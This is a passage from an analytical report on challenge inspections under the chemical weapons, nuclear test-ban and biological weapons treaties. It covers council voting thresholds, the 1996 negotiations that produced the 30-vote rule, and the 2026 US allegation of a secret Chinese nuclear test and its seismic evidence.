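A government may also fear that requesting an inspection would prompt a request in return. Russia suggested in 2018 that the Salisbury poison might have come from Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles away. If Britain had requested an inspection in Russia, Russia could have requested one at Porton Down. The United States has similar reasons to worry because it has many military and industrial secrets.

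Greengarden suggests that several states could file a request jointly to spread this risk, and expects the council to block a retaliatory request from Syria as frivolous. Both ideas seem too optimistic. Syria could have filed a request against every member of the coalition. The council would have needed 31 votes to block each one, and Syria's friends and governments that wanted to stay out of the dispute could have withheld theirs.

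There is no direct evidence that fear of retaliation decided any of these cases. Such fear also explains little about Chad or Benin, which have fewer industrial secrets to protect than the United States.

A state might take offence if another requested an inspection without consulting it first. China, Iran and Russia have held that a state must exhaust all consultations before it requests an inspection. The European Union answers that negotiators weakened an earlier draft that had made consultation a duty. Either way, this dispute can't explain why no state requested an inspection after consultations had failed. Members had already given as much warning as courtesy could require when they questioned Russia about Navalny and raised Sudan in the council.

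One possible explanation is that the accused state was powerful or had a powerful ally. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and put its own forces in the country. In the Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine cases, Russia was itself the accused. A powerful state has at most one vote on the executive council, but it can make an inspection pointless by obstructing the inspectors, disputing their report and vetoing any action by the Security Council. This explanation fits the Syrian and Russian cases well and Sudan less well, and it does little to explain the American decision on Iran in 2000.

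Governments may have chosen other tools over challenge inspections because they could control them. States clearly preferred procedures that did not force anyone to open a site. The fact-finding mission gave them evidence from Syria without a public confrontation over access, and technical assistance let Britain and Germany identify the poison quickly. But governments also used missiles and sanctions on a country's airlines, which are no milder than inspections. The United States could decide when to impose sanctions on Sudan and when to lift them, but it could not have controlled what inspectors reported after a challenge inspection.

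The cases suggest that states have held back mainly because the requesting state risks more than it is likely to gain. It takes the blame if inspectors find nothing, and it may get no action even if they find something. The accused state could also refuse to let the inspectors in. Refusal would itself be a breach and would help the accuser politically, but Greengarden concedes that it could also damage the whole procedure.

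### How much the vote can explain

No request has ever reached the council, so there is no record of how members would vote. In the two best-documented cases, the figures make it unlikely that a government chose not to request an inspection because it expected to lose the vote, though this might have happened in other cases.

Greengarden lists 12 council members in April 2018, including the United States, that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the air strikes. If none of them had voted to block an American request for a challenge inspection, at most 29 members could have done so, two fewer than needed.

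An American request about Sudan would also be fairly safe. Until May 2027 both countries have seats on the council, so the other nine members of the Western group could save the request by declining to oppose it. Sudan then loses its seat under a decision the conference approved in November 2026. After that, an American request would be slightly easier to stop, because Sudan's successor could vote and the United States would need ten members, instead of nine, to decline to oppose it.

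The special procedure for Syria is better evidence still, because it removed the council's vote altogether. If fear of losing a vote had been the main obstacle, some member should have named a site after 2013, but none did. The test is imperfect because the director-general could still refuse and states soon had the fact-finding mission as an alternative. But it suggests that states may not request inspections even when the council can't block them.

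The red light may even discourage some requests, because it makes a retaliatory request as hard to stop as an honest one. A government with many secrets might feel safer requesting an inspection if it knew that the council could easily block a retaliatory request.

The council's ordinary voting rule probably matters more, because the council still needs 28 votes to act on an inspection report. In 2017 it failed to agree on any action after the Security Council's investigators had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. Russia and Iran sponsored a draft decision that questioned the findings, and the United States and three partners sponsored one that accepted them. A government that remembered this could reasonably expect the council to let its requested inspection go ahead but then fail to agree on the results.

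### Could an unused right still deter?

Defenders of the challenge inspection reply that nearly 30 years without a request could mean the threat of one has deterred cheating. They argue that a government considering a secret plant must allow for the chance that a neighbour, a defector or a satellite will expose it and that inspectors will arrive within days.

States seem to take the possibility of a challenge inspection seriously enough to prepare for one. They have held practice inspections, including a trial in the United States in 2001 and an international exercise in 2011. These exercises show that officials think an inspection is possible, but they are little evidence of whether the prospect would stop a government that wanted chemical weapons.

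Syria kept undeclared weapons and repeatedly used chemical weapons while it was a member, which is strong evidence against the argument that the right to request an inspection deters violations. Sudan will be further evidence against it if the allegations are true. The right did not deter Assad, though it might have deterred others who were less desperate. Most of the convention's 193 members probably never wanted chemical weapons, so their compliance is not evidence either way.

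Tucker argued that the longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more political the first request will become and the more proof other members will expect. If he was right, any deterrent effect has probably weakened since 1997.

Syrian records or former officials may provide better evidence of whether Assad's government ever considered the possibility of a challenge inspection when it decided what to declare and where to hide the rest. A memo that advised against keeping a site because inspectors might come would support the deterrence argument. Records of officials discussing foreign air strikes and spies at length without ever mentioning Article IX would weaken it. The hiding places alone can't show whether Syria feared an inspection. American officials believed in 2018 that Syria had put some chemicals in schools and apartment buildings, but a government might do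 that to protect the chemicals from either bombs or inspectors.

A first request for a challenge inspection would provide another test. If several members corrected their declarations in the following months, they had probably been counting on no state ever making one.

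## The nuclear test ban: inspection needs 30 of 51 council votes

No council has ever voted on an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty is not in force. It opened for signature in September 1996, and the Arms Control Association counts 187 signatures and 177 ratifications. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them still have to: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

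A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the International Monitoring System and prepares for inspections. However, governments may not use the system's data to verify compliance until the treaty takes effect, as Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections*, a legal guide from the commission. The commission can rehearse inspections in the field but has no way to test how the 51 governments on the council would vote on a real accusation.

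### Four days to decide

Any member may request an inspection on another member's territory or in an area that no state controls, such as the high seas. Inspectors must clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, gather facts that help identify who was responsible. The request must give the location and estimated time of the suspected explosion, the boundaries of the area to inspect, and the data behind the suspicion. Negotiators argued until the last weeks of the talks over whether those data could include a state's own intelligence.

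The deadlines in the table come from Article IV and the treaty's protocol. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* gives the article's text and a history of the talks.

| Time since the council received the request | Latest point for each step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The director-general acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | The director-general passes it to the accused state |
| 24 hours | The director-general sends it to all members |
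| About 78 hours | The accused state explains, if the director-general asked at hour six |
| 96 hours | The council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors reach the country |
| 9 days | Inspectors start work in the area |

If the accused state takes the full 72 hours to explain, the council may have only about 18 hours to consider the explanation. Refusing to answer doesn't delay the vote, which the council must still hold by hour 96. The requesting state can withdraw its request if the explanation satisfies it.

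The secretariat starts preparing as soon as the request is complete, before the council votes, because an approval at the end of day four leaves only two days to get the team to the country. The protocol, in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, allows up to 40 inspectors, or more during drilling, and an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may have its nationals on the team.

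The secretariat distributes data and can screen out events that look natural, but Tabassi and colleagues stress that it is up to governments to judge what an event was. Council members therefore have four days to decide whether a tremor might have been a bomb. The secretariat's data centre can lend them experts, though many governments will depend on what larger countries tell them.

### Twenty-two members can block a request

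Thirty of 51 votes is 58.8 percent, slightly less than the three fifths people often cite. Three fifths of 51 is 30.6, so a three-fifths rule would require 31 votes.

An inspection cannot go ahead if 22 members don't vote for it. If the requesting and inspected states both sit on the council, neither can vote, so the requesting state needs 30 of the other 49 votes (61 percent), and 20 members are enough to block. As under the chemical treaty, members at least two years behind on their contributions normally can't vote either.

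The treaty divides the seats among six regions.

| Regional group | Seats | Some of the states in it |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | Britain, France, Turkey, United States |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | Brazil, Cuba, Mexico |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | Australia, China, Japan, North Korea |
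| Eastern Europe | 7 | Poland, Russia, Ukraine |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan |

If each group voted as a bloc, any four could approve an inspection, since the four smallest have 31 votes. No three could, because the three largest have only 29. Any three groups could therefore block an inspection by withholding their votes. Two groups normally could not, but the African and Western groups could do so together if the dispute were between two council members from other regions, because that would leave 29 votes, one too few.

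Members of a regional group would seldom all vote together, since Japan and North Korea share one group and Israel and Iran share another. But because an inspection needs 30 votes, a requesting state can't rely on its own region and a few allies. It needs support from much of the world, including governments that have no dispute with the accused state and no seismologists to advise them.

The 30-vote requirement will matter most in doubtful cases. A large explosion would show up clearly at many stations, and the requesting state would probably find its 30 votes. A small or muffled one might leave signals that experts interpret differently. An inspection would be most useful then, but a cautious government would also find it easiest to justify abstaining.

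### The filter reverses once inspectors are at work

The treaty uses a green-light filter for starting an inspection and a red-light filter for continuing it. The team must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members, a majority of the council, vote within 72 hours to stop it.

| Decision | If the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that |
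|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | It does not start | 30 in favour |
| Continue after the progress report | It continues | 26 against |
| Drill | There is no drilling | 26 in favour |
| Extend beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | It ends | 26 in favour |
| End early, on the team's recommendation | It ends | 34 against ending |

Suppose an inspection starts with exactly 30 votes. Stopping it after the progress report takes 26 votes, so the 21 members who did not support it would all have to vote against it and win over five of the 30. If the two states in the dispute are among the 21, they still can't vote, and the opponents would have to win over seven. Because abstentions don't count toward either total, they help the accused state in the first vote and the inspectors in the second.

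There is a good case for switching filters at the progress report, because by then the council has its own inspectors' findings and no longer depends on the requesting state's evidence and the inspected state's denial. The switch also prevents the inspected state from ending the inspection merely by keeping the council divided.

The more intrusive work comes after the switch. In the first period, the team can look around, measure radioactivity, take samples and listen for aftershocks. Afterwards, it can also generate its own seismic signals, use ground-penetrating radar and map small changes in gravity and magnetism that might reveal a cavity or buried cables. According to Tabassi and colleagues, the inspected state must then also let inspectors into buildings where their task requires it. The state can still declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres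 in total, but it must admit a few inspectors even to those if the team shows a credible need.

Drilling is the only technique that always needs its own vote. If the other methods point to a cavity, the team can ask to drill into it for radioactive samples, which might settle whether a nuclear explosion took place. It can ask at any time, and the council has 72 hours to decide. Approval takes 26 votes, four fewer than the inspection itself, even though drilling is the most intrusive thing the inspectors can do. The difference comes from how governments arrived at the number 30.

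### How the negotiators arrived at 30

Negotiators in Geneva spent most of 1994 and 1995 on technical questions, such as what traces a secret test would leave. They did not seriously bargain over the vote until 1996, the final year of the talks.

The United States had weakened its own proposal for challenge inspections during the chemical weapons talks, but for the test ban it again demanded quick access and simple decisions. It preferred a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless a simple majority voted to stop it. It argued that a "green light" system, in which an inspection would need a vote to approve it, would lead to politicking and delay while the evidence disappeared. Britain and France also wanted speed but were more willing to compromise on the vote.

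China feared espionage and interference in its affairs. It proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, then up to three weeks of deliberation and preparation, and a two-thirds vote before each phase of an inspection. According to Johnson, China argued in the separate talks on monitoring stations that xenon-133, one of the gases that can reveal a nuclear test, would disappear after two weeks. Under China's proposed timetable, inspectors might not have set out until 24 days after the request, too late to find the gas.

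Russia also wanted a two-thirds majority, but with a decision within seven days. It regarded inspections as essential but exceptional, and expected governments to try everything else first. India and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultations, then approval by two thirds or three quarters of the council. Pakistan questioned the need for haste, arguing that a state could camouflage a test so well that inspectors would find hardly any gas or aftershocks, however early they arrived.

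Israel usually stayed close to American positions, but not on this subject. It worried that hostile neighbours would repeatedly demand inspections of Dimona, its nuclear facility in the Negev desert, or other sensitive sites. It asked for a two-thirds vote, ten days of consultation and clarification before any request reached the council, and the right to exclude sensitive facilities. It also wanted the primary right to request an inspection to belong to the secretariat, which had no territorial or military quarrel with Israel, rather than to individual states.

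Israel's worry was plausible. A neighbour couldn't simply ask to see the reactor at Dimona, because an inspection must concern a suspected explosion. But an inspection area can be up to 50 kilometres across, so a request about an unexplained tremor in the Negev might include the reactor site.

Iran and Australia each put forward a complete draft treaty in February 1996. Both proposed that a short first phase of inspection go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, and that a more intrusive second phase require approval by two thirds of the council. Iran would have required three quarters of the council to stop the first phase. Australia would have required two thirds to stop it if the request used data from the monitoring system, but two thirds to approve it if the request relied only on national technical means.

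The table applies every proposal to a council of 51 to make them easier to compare, although Iran's draft proposed 65 members and Australia's 41. It lists the rules from easiest to hardest for the requesting state.

| Proposal for starting an inspection | Filter | Votes on a council of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's draft | Red light, three quarters | 39 against to stop it |
| Australia's draft, with monitoring data | Red light, two thirds | 34 against to stop it |
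| American preference | Red light, simple majority | 26 against to stop it |
| Chair's drafts of May and June 1996 | Green light, simple majority | 26 in favour |
| Final treaty | Green light, fixed number | 30 in favour |
| China, Russia and Israel | Green light, two thirds | 34 in favour |
| Strictest version from India and Pakistan | Green light, three quarters | 39 in favour |

Iran's voting rule would have made it harder to stop an inspection than the American one. Iran could accept this because its draft allowed only monitoring data as the basis for a request. All members can check such data, so a state worried about abuse has less reason to insist on a strict vote. The final treaty, however, also allowed evidence from national technical means, as the United States had insisted. Once China accepted this, it concentrated on getting a stricter vote.

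The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a compromise. His draft of 28 May 1996 required a simple majority of the council to approve an inspection. The Americans thought this too strict but said they could accept it. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, rejected it. He pointed out that the same draft let the council decide procedural matters by simple majority but required two thirds for matters of substance, and argued that sending inspectors into a country had to be a matter of substance.

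The argument was strong as a reading of the text, but it did less to answer the American concern that the council might never reach 34 votes.

Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June. Sha then moved down from two thirds to three fifths, after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. The United States refused to go above a simple majority. In early August China and the United States negotiated directly, and Sha made clear that China would not sign without a concession. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from the Stanford research centre CISAC, possible abuse of inspections was one of two issues on which China held firm late in the talks.

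The Americans gave way and accepted "at least 30 affirmative votes" because India was already walking away from the treaty and they did not want China to follow. Their ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, acknowledged that China feared being outnumbered on the council by the United States and its allies, though he didn't think the fear was justified.

Thirty is exactly halfway between the 26 votes of Ramaker's draft and the 34 that China first wanted. To see what the change was worth to China, suppose the United States requests an inspection there and both have council seats. Suppose also, generously, that every other Western member and every East European one votes in favour, including Russia if it has a seat. That makes 16 votes. The United States would then need some of the 33 other members who can vote:

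- 10 of them under a simple majority;
- 14 under the final rule;
- 18 under two thirds.

China's fear that an American bloc would outvote it looks exaggerated even under a simple majority of 26. But the four extra votes needed to reach 30 would all have to come from Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, where China could expect more sympathy.

Ramaker had declared the negotiations over at the end of June and had refused to reopen his text for other objections, so he tried to present the new vote requirement as one of several procedural changes. The Acronym Institute calls it the only substantive amendment to the June text. The deal raised the number of votes needed to start an inspection but left the other vote requirements unchanged, which is why drilling needs only 26 votes.

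The deal helped secure China's signature, but the rule has not taken effect. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

### Penalties for a request the council has stopped

The treaty adds penalties to the vote. If a request was frivolous or abusive, the council must consider whether to act against the requesting state. Article IV lists three measures, though the council may choose others:

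- charging the state for the secretariat's preparations;
- suspending its right to request inspections for a period;
- suspending its right to serve on the council for a period.

These measures apply only if the council refused the request, or ended an inspection, because the request was frivolous or abusive. Falling short of 30 votes is not enough, since a request may fail simply because 22 governments were unsure about the seismic data.

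To penalise the requesting state, the council would have to make a separate judgement about its conduct. The council's ordinary two-thirds rule appears to apply, as in the chemical treaty. If so, a penalty would need 34 votes, four more than an inspection, and 18 members could block it by abstaining.

This list does not cover an abusive request that wins 30 votes and leads to a completed inspection. The council must still review whether the requesting state abused its right, but it must then use the general provisions on compliance. These work much as they do in the chemical treaty, where the conference can suspend a state only after it has missed a deadline to put matters right. The quicker penalties therefore apply only to requests that the council stopped, which will usually have done less harm than an abusive inspection that was completed.

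These penalties matter because the vote can keep inspectors out of the accused state but cannot prevent the accusation. Every member learns of a request within a day, and the accused state has three days to explain itself. A government that only wants to embarrass a rival can lose the vote badly, still get the publicity it wanted, and file again a month later. The treaty does not require a state to host two inspections at the same time, but it sets no limit on the number of requests.

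Suspending the right to request inspections would stop this, and it is the penalty that best answers Israel's fear of repeated requests. Charging the state for preparations matters much less, since the secretariat will have worked for no more than four days when the council refuses a request. The threat of losing a council seat matters more to a major power than to a small state, which may wait years for its turn anyway. The treaty reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states with relevant nuclear capabilities, so the major powers have a good chance of sitting almost continuously.

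Penalties could also deter honest requests, but imposing one takes 34 votes, so a state with a reasonable number of supporters on the council is unlikely to be penalized. A state with few supporters runs a greater risk, and it would also have the most trouble getting 30 votes for an inspection.

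## What counts as evidence of a secret nuclear test

A request for an inspection under the test-ban treaty may rest on monitoring data, on technical information from national technical means, or on both. This rule came out of a long dispute over national intelligence. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, based largely on one faint seismic signal. No country could request an inspection because the treaty is not in force, but the case illustrates the rule's uses and limits.

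### The quarrel over national intelligence

The United States wanted to admit data of any kind as evidence, and its ambassador, Ledogar, said it would not accept a treaty that didn't allow this. Johnson reports that American negotiators often cited Iraq, whose well-developed nuclear programme came to light only in 1991, as proof that governments couldn't rely on a shared monitoring system alone.

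China and Pakistan opposed using national intelligence as evidence. Both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, and China called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". Many developing countries shared the concern, because only a few states own good satellites and the mandate for the talks called for a treaty that all members could verify. The Americans replied that the mandate also called for effective verification.

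China accepted satellite monitoring in principle. It had proposed that the monitoring system include its own internationally funded satellites, along with about 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive and expected to get what they needed from national and commercial ones. China therefore had a fair complaint when the United States later wanted to use national satellites as evidence, because other governments had rejected the shared ones partly on the grounds that national ones existed.

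Several governments sought a compromise. Russia would accept a state's own data if it was of the kind the monitoring system produces, such as seismic readings, but wanted to exclude intercepted communications and human sources, which it regarded as espionage. A practical argument for this distinction is that other governments can check a seismic reading against data from their own instruments but can't cross-examine an informant.

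| Government | Could national information support a request? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes, of any kind |
| Russia | Yes, but not intercepts or human sources |
| France | Yes, but with a different weight from monitoring data |
| Australia | Yes, but a request based only on it would face a harder vote |
| Iran | Only as a supplement to monitoring data |
| China and Pakistan | No |

France's proposal did not say who would weigh the evidence. South Africa suggested that the treaty organisation evaluate national data. Israel suggested that states give such data to the organisation's data centre, or even give it direct access to some of their systems. Without an arrangement like these, it's hard to see what giving evidence a different weight would mean, because each council member has one vote and can cast it for any reason.

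Australia proposed that an inspection requested using monitoring data should go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it (a "red light" procedure). A request that relied only on national information would need the Council's approval (a "green light" procedure). This would have given a requesting state a strong reason to include some monitoring data, however weak.

### What the final wording lets in

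Ramaker, who chaired the talks, issued a text on 28 June 1996 that admitted evidence from national technical means used in a way "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law", which negotiators understood to exclude espionage. This satisfied the United States and Russia. China, Pakistan, India and Iran still objected, so Ramaker left the text unchanged but put a statement on the record that verification would rely on objective information and respect members' sovereignty.

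The treaty applies the same voting rule whatever admissible evidence supports a request, rejecting French and Australian proposals to vary the rule by type of evidence. Satellite images are admissible and an informant's account probably isn't, but the status of intercepted calls is less clear. Russia wanted the treaty to exclude them explicitly, but it doesn't, and governments disagree about when intercepting another country's communications breaks international law.

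The rule limits what a state may base its request on, but it can't stop a government from privately showing an ally an intercept. Persuading everyone else may be harder. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that other members may not understand or trust national evidence even when a state is willing to share it.

### The accusation and the replies

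On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. His speech appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of its energy enters the rock as seismic waves. He also said that China had prepared tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons", and that the Chinese army hid the tests because it knew they violated China's commitments.

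Seismometers can't record a planned yield or an army's motives. If the claims about these are right, they presumably come from intercepts, documents or people, the sources Russia wanted to exclude as evidence.

Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban organisation, responded the same day that its network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question (CTBTO, 2026). China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this in China's defence on 11 February (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). A ministry spokesman in Beijing called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026).

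On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details that seismologists had been looking for. In the Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), he put the explosion at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at 2.75. Station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, part of the International Monitoring System, recorded the signal.

Floyd then issued a second statement. The network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO (2026) could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. This is consistent with the first statement, which had seemed to clear China more fully than it did. The network can't identify a nuclear test below about 500 tonnes, so it can't rule out one that small. China kept to its denial. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson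 Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026) records that a spokesperson, asked about the two events, called the accusation unsubstantiated.

### Why the signals could not settle it

The signal was tiny compared with those from known tests at Lop Nor. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten known tests there between 1990 and 1996. Each whole step in magnitude means seismic waves ten times larger, so even the smallest of those tests produced waves about 140 times as large as the ones in this signal. The station Yeaw cited is more than 700 kilometres from the test site.

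According to SpaceWar, Yeaw estimated on 23 February that a nuclear explosion would have had a yield of 10 tonnes, a fiftieth of what the network can reliably identify. If the estimate assumes that no chamber muffled the blast, the real explosion could have been much larger. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that a chamber in hard rock could make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller. The actual yield would then be 200 to 400 tonnes, which fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a reduction of only five to ten times for long, tunnel-like chambers, which would mean 50 to 100 tonnes. The signal may not have come from a nuclear test, but if it did, the yield could have been anywhere from 10 to 400 tonnes.

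Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards and produces strong compressional waves, while a slipping fault usually produces stronger shear waves. The compressional waves were stronger in this event, so Yeaw concluded that it was almost certainly an explosion. He also ruled out mining, because mines usually fire charges in a rapid series and this looked like a single blast.

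NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal and agreed that it could be consistent with an explosion. But it warned that earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said much the same in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

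A strong seismic event at Lop Nor is easier to judge than a weak one. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* examines a magnitude 4.8 event about 25 kilometres from the test tunnels. Seismic stations across central Asia recorded it clearly, and its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests.

The location is a further problem, which the public argument largely overlooked. The coordinates in Floyd's second statement put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. An underground explosion can produce a second jolt when its cavity collapses, but the collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion. Both points are also some 130 to 140 kilometres from the test tunnels, although Yeaw placed the explosion right near the test site. None of this disproves Yeaw's account. NORSAR said it could not determine the location precisely, and estimates for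 such weak signals could be far off.

Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020, searching for signals resembling those of known events. The search found 30 events across a large area of north-western China, 12 of them on 22 June. Kitov thinks mining and other industry caused most of them, partly because of the time of day they occurred, and does not identify any as the alleged test. The organisation's analysts had listed only one event in the area on 22 June. It was far stronger and came more than an hour after the time Yeaw gave.

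The strength of the 09:18 signal as evidence therefore depends on how American analysts came to suspect 22 June. If an intercept or a source had already pointed to that date, a matching signal would be fairly good corroboration. If they instead searched years of recordings for anything that looked like an explosion, they were likely to find something. DiNanno didn't say in his speech how they arrived at the date, and the answer may well be secret.

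Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found that images of the site neither supported nor disproved the allegation. Seismic stations closer to Lop Nor would be more useful for judging a future allegation. According to the Star Tribune, Yeaw said that China had refused to allow them as close as the United States accepts them to its own test site in Nevada.

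### A thought experiment: the United States requests an inspection

Suppose the treaty had been in force since before 2020, the United States and China were both members with council seats, and the United States requested an inspection on 6 February 2026. Suppose also that the request included everything that became public that month, and that the council was willing to consider an event nearly six years old.

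The request would meet the evidence rule without secret intelligence, because the Makanchi recording is monitoring data. The United States would not have to prove that China had tested a weapon, since an inspection is meant to find that out. Chalmers and Wingo quote a British view that no remote method can establish beyond doubt that an underground event was man-made and nuclear. The United States would have to report in its request any attempt to get an explanation from China, or say why it hadn't made one.

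The hardest part for the United States would be drawing the inspection area, which can be no more than 50 kilometres wide. The organisation's two estimated locations are too far apart to fit into one area, and both are too far from the tunnels to share an area with them. The Americans could send inspectors to one of the estimated locations in the desert, which might be wrong, or to the tunnels, even though the published coordinates are elsewhere. They would probably choose the tunnels and ask the council to trust their other intelligence.

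Such a file would have exposed a flaw in Australia's proposal. The file would have qualified for the easier vote because it contained a recording from the shared network, even though the choice of site depended on national intelligence. France's idea of weighing the evidence would have suited the case better, but no one had worked out how to do it.

### What nearly six years does to the traces

By 6 February 2026, 2,055 days had passed since the alleged test. Johnson lists the traces of nuclear testing that experts identified during the treaty talks. The table adds how the delay would have affected them, based on standard half-lives for the radioactive substances. Caesium-137 is an example of the radioactivity that stays underground.

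| Trace | Condition in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aftershocks | Almost certainly over |
| Xenon-133, half-life about 5 days | Gone |
| Argon-37, half-life 35 days | Gone, after nearly 59 half-lives |
| Roads, debris and excavated rock | Easy to remove or explain |
| Underground chamber or crushed rock | Still there, unless China had filled or dug it out |
| Caesium-137, half-life about 30 years | About 88 percent left |

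Inspectors would have had to look for a chamber and radioactive material inside it. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion requires a chamber about 20 metres in radius. If the volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, hiding 200 to 400 tonnes would require a radius of about 12 to 15 metres. Ground-penetrating radar or gravity measurements might find a chamber that size, depending on its depth, but an empty chamber is not proof of a nuclear test. Inspectors would probably need to get inside or drill, and drilling requires another vote.

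Even radioactive samples might not prove that a test took place in 2020, because China used Lop Nor for earlier nuclear tests. Inspectors would have to date the material to 2020, for example by comparing substances that decay at different speeds. According to a newspaper report that Liang cites, China has also resumed drilling and construction at the site in recent years, which would give it an innocent explanation for disturbed ground.

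The chance of finding evidence also depends on the size of the explosion. Chalmers and Wingo report that an inspection is now highly likely to find evidence of a nuclear explosion above about 100 tonnes. A muffled test of 200 to 400 tonnes would be above that level, and an unmuffled one of 10 tonnes well below it. Their assessment almost certainly does not cover inspections that begin six years after the explosion.

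### How a sceptical government might vote

A council member that distrusts American intelligence and has no seismologists of its own could ask the organisation's data centre to analyse the recording. The treaty's protocol, as published by the U.S. Department of State, makes this service free within reasonable limits. The member would probably get an answer much like NORSAR's, and it would probably ignore the American claims that nobody else can check.

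A government judging the accusation would also notice its timing. In October 2025 President Trump had said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno made the accusation while explaining what that meant. Even a government that didn't believe China could suspect that the United States wanted a justification for testing. The delay would add to that suspicion, and the United States would have to explain why it had waited more than five years if its evidence was good. There may be an innocent reason, such as better analysis of old data.

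This government would most likely abstain, which has the same effect as voting against because an inspection needs 30 votes in favour. Others would have similar reasons to abstain. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted on 17 February that no other government had confirmed the allegation. The request would probably fail, although some American allies might vote for it without having publicly endorsed the accusation.

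The best argument for a yes vote is that it requires no trust in the United States. The inspectors would work for the organisation, and none could be American or Chinese. A sceptical state could vote to send them to test an accusation it didn't believe. That would have been a strong argument in July 2020, when inspectors might still have found xenon or argon, or a conspicuous lack of them. By 2026 a sceptical state had much less reason to vote yes, because an inspection that found nothing would hardly have cleared China.

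## Biological weapons: the failed protocol of 2001 and Russia's complaint of 2022

An underground nuclear test leaves a cavity and radioactive material, but a biological weapons programme may leave only a fermenter that a vaccine maker could also own. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans such programmes but has no inspectors, executive council or challenge inspections. Between 1995 and 2001, its members tried to add all three in a supplementary treaty, known as the protocol.

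By early 2001 the negotiators' working draft contained about 1,400 square brackets around wording they had not agreed on. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock with his own 210-page compromise text. According to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001), Tóth intended the text to make "all delegations unhappy", as a sign that everyone had given something up.

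### Five investigations and their votes

Tóth's text provided for an organisation of about 250 staff and an executive council of 51 members. A state could request a facility investigation of a suspect laboratory or factory. It could also request a field investigation of an area where someone might have released a biological agent, after an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease.

The voting rule depended on the type of investigation and on whose territory it would take place. *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* (Brugger) lists the required majorities. According to *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), the council would calculate them from the members present and voting, so abstentions would not count. The last column of the table assumes that 15 of the 51 members abstain or stay away, which leaves 36 votes.

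| Investigation | Rule | Votes in favour that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged attack, requesting state's own territory | Red light, three quarters to stop it | 10 |
| Disease outbreak, requesting state's own territory | Red light, two thirds to stop it | 13 |
| Alleged attack, another state's territory | Red light, simple majority to stop it | 18 |
| Disease outbreak, another state's territory | Green light, simple majority to approve it | 19 |
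| Suspect facility | Green light, simple majority to approve it | 19 |

The text used both red-light and green-light filters. Where a simple majority of the votes cast decided, the choice between them mattered only if the council tied or never voted. The rules differed more between investigations on the requesting state's own territory and those elsewhere.

The three-quarters rule in Tóth's text also protected the requesting state less than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which stopping an inspection always takes 31 votes. Tóth's text counted three-quarters of the members voting, so stopping an inspection would have taken 27 votes if 36 members voted and 15 if 20 did.

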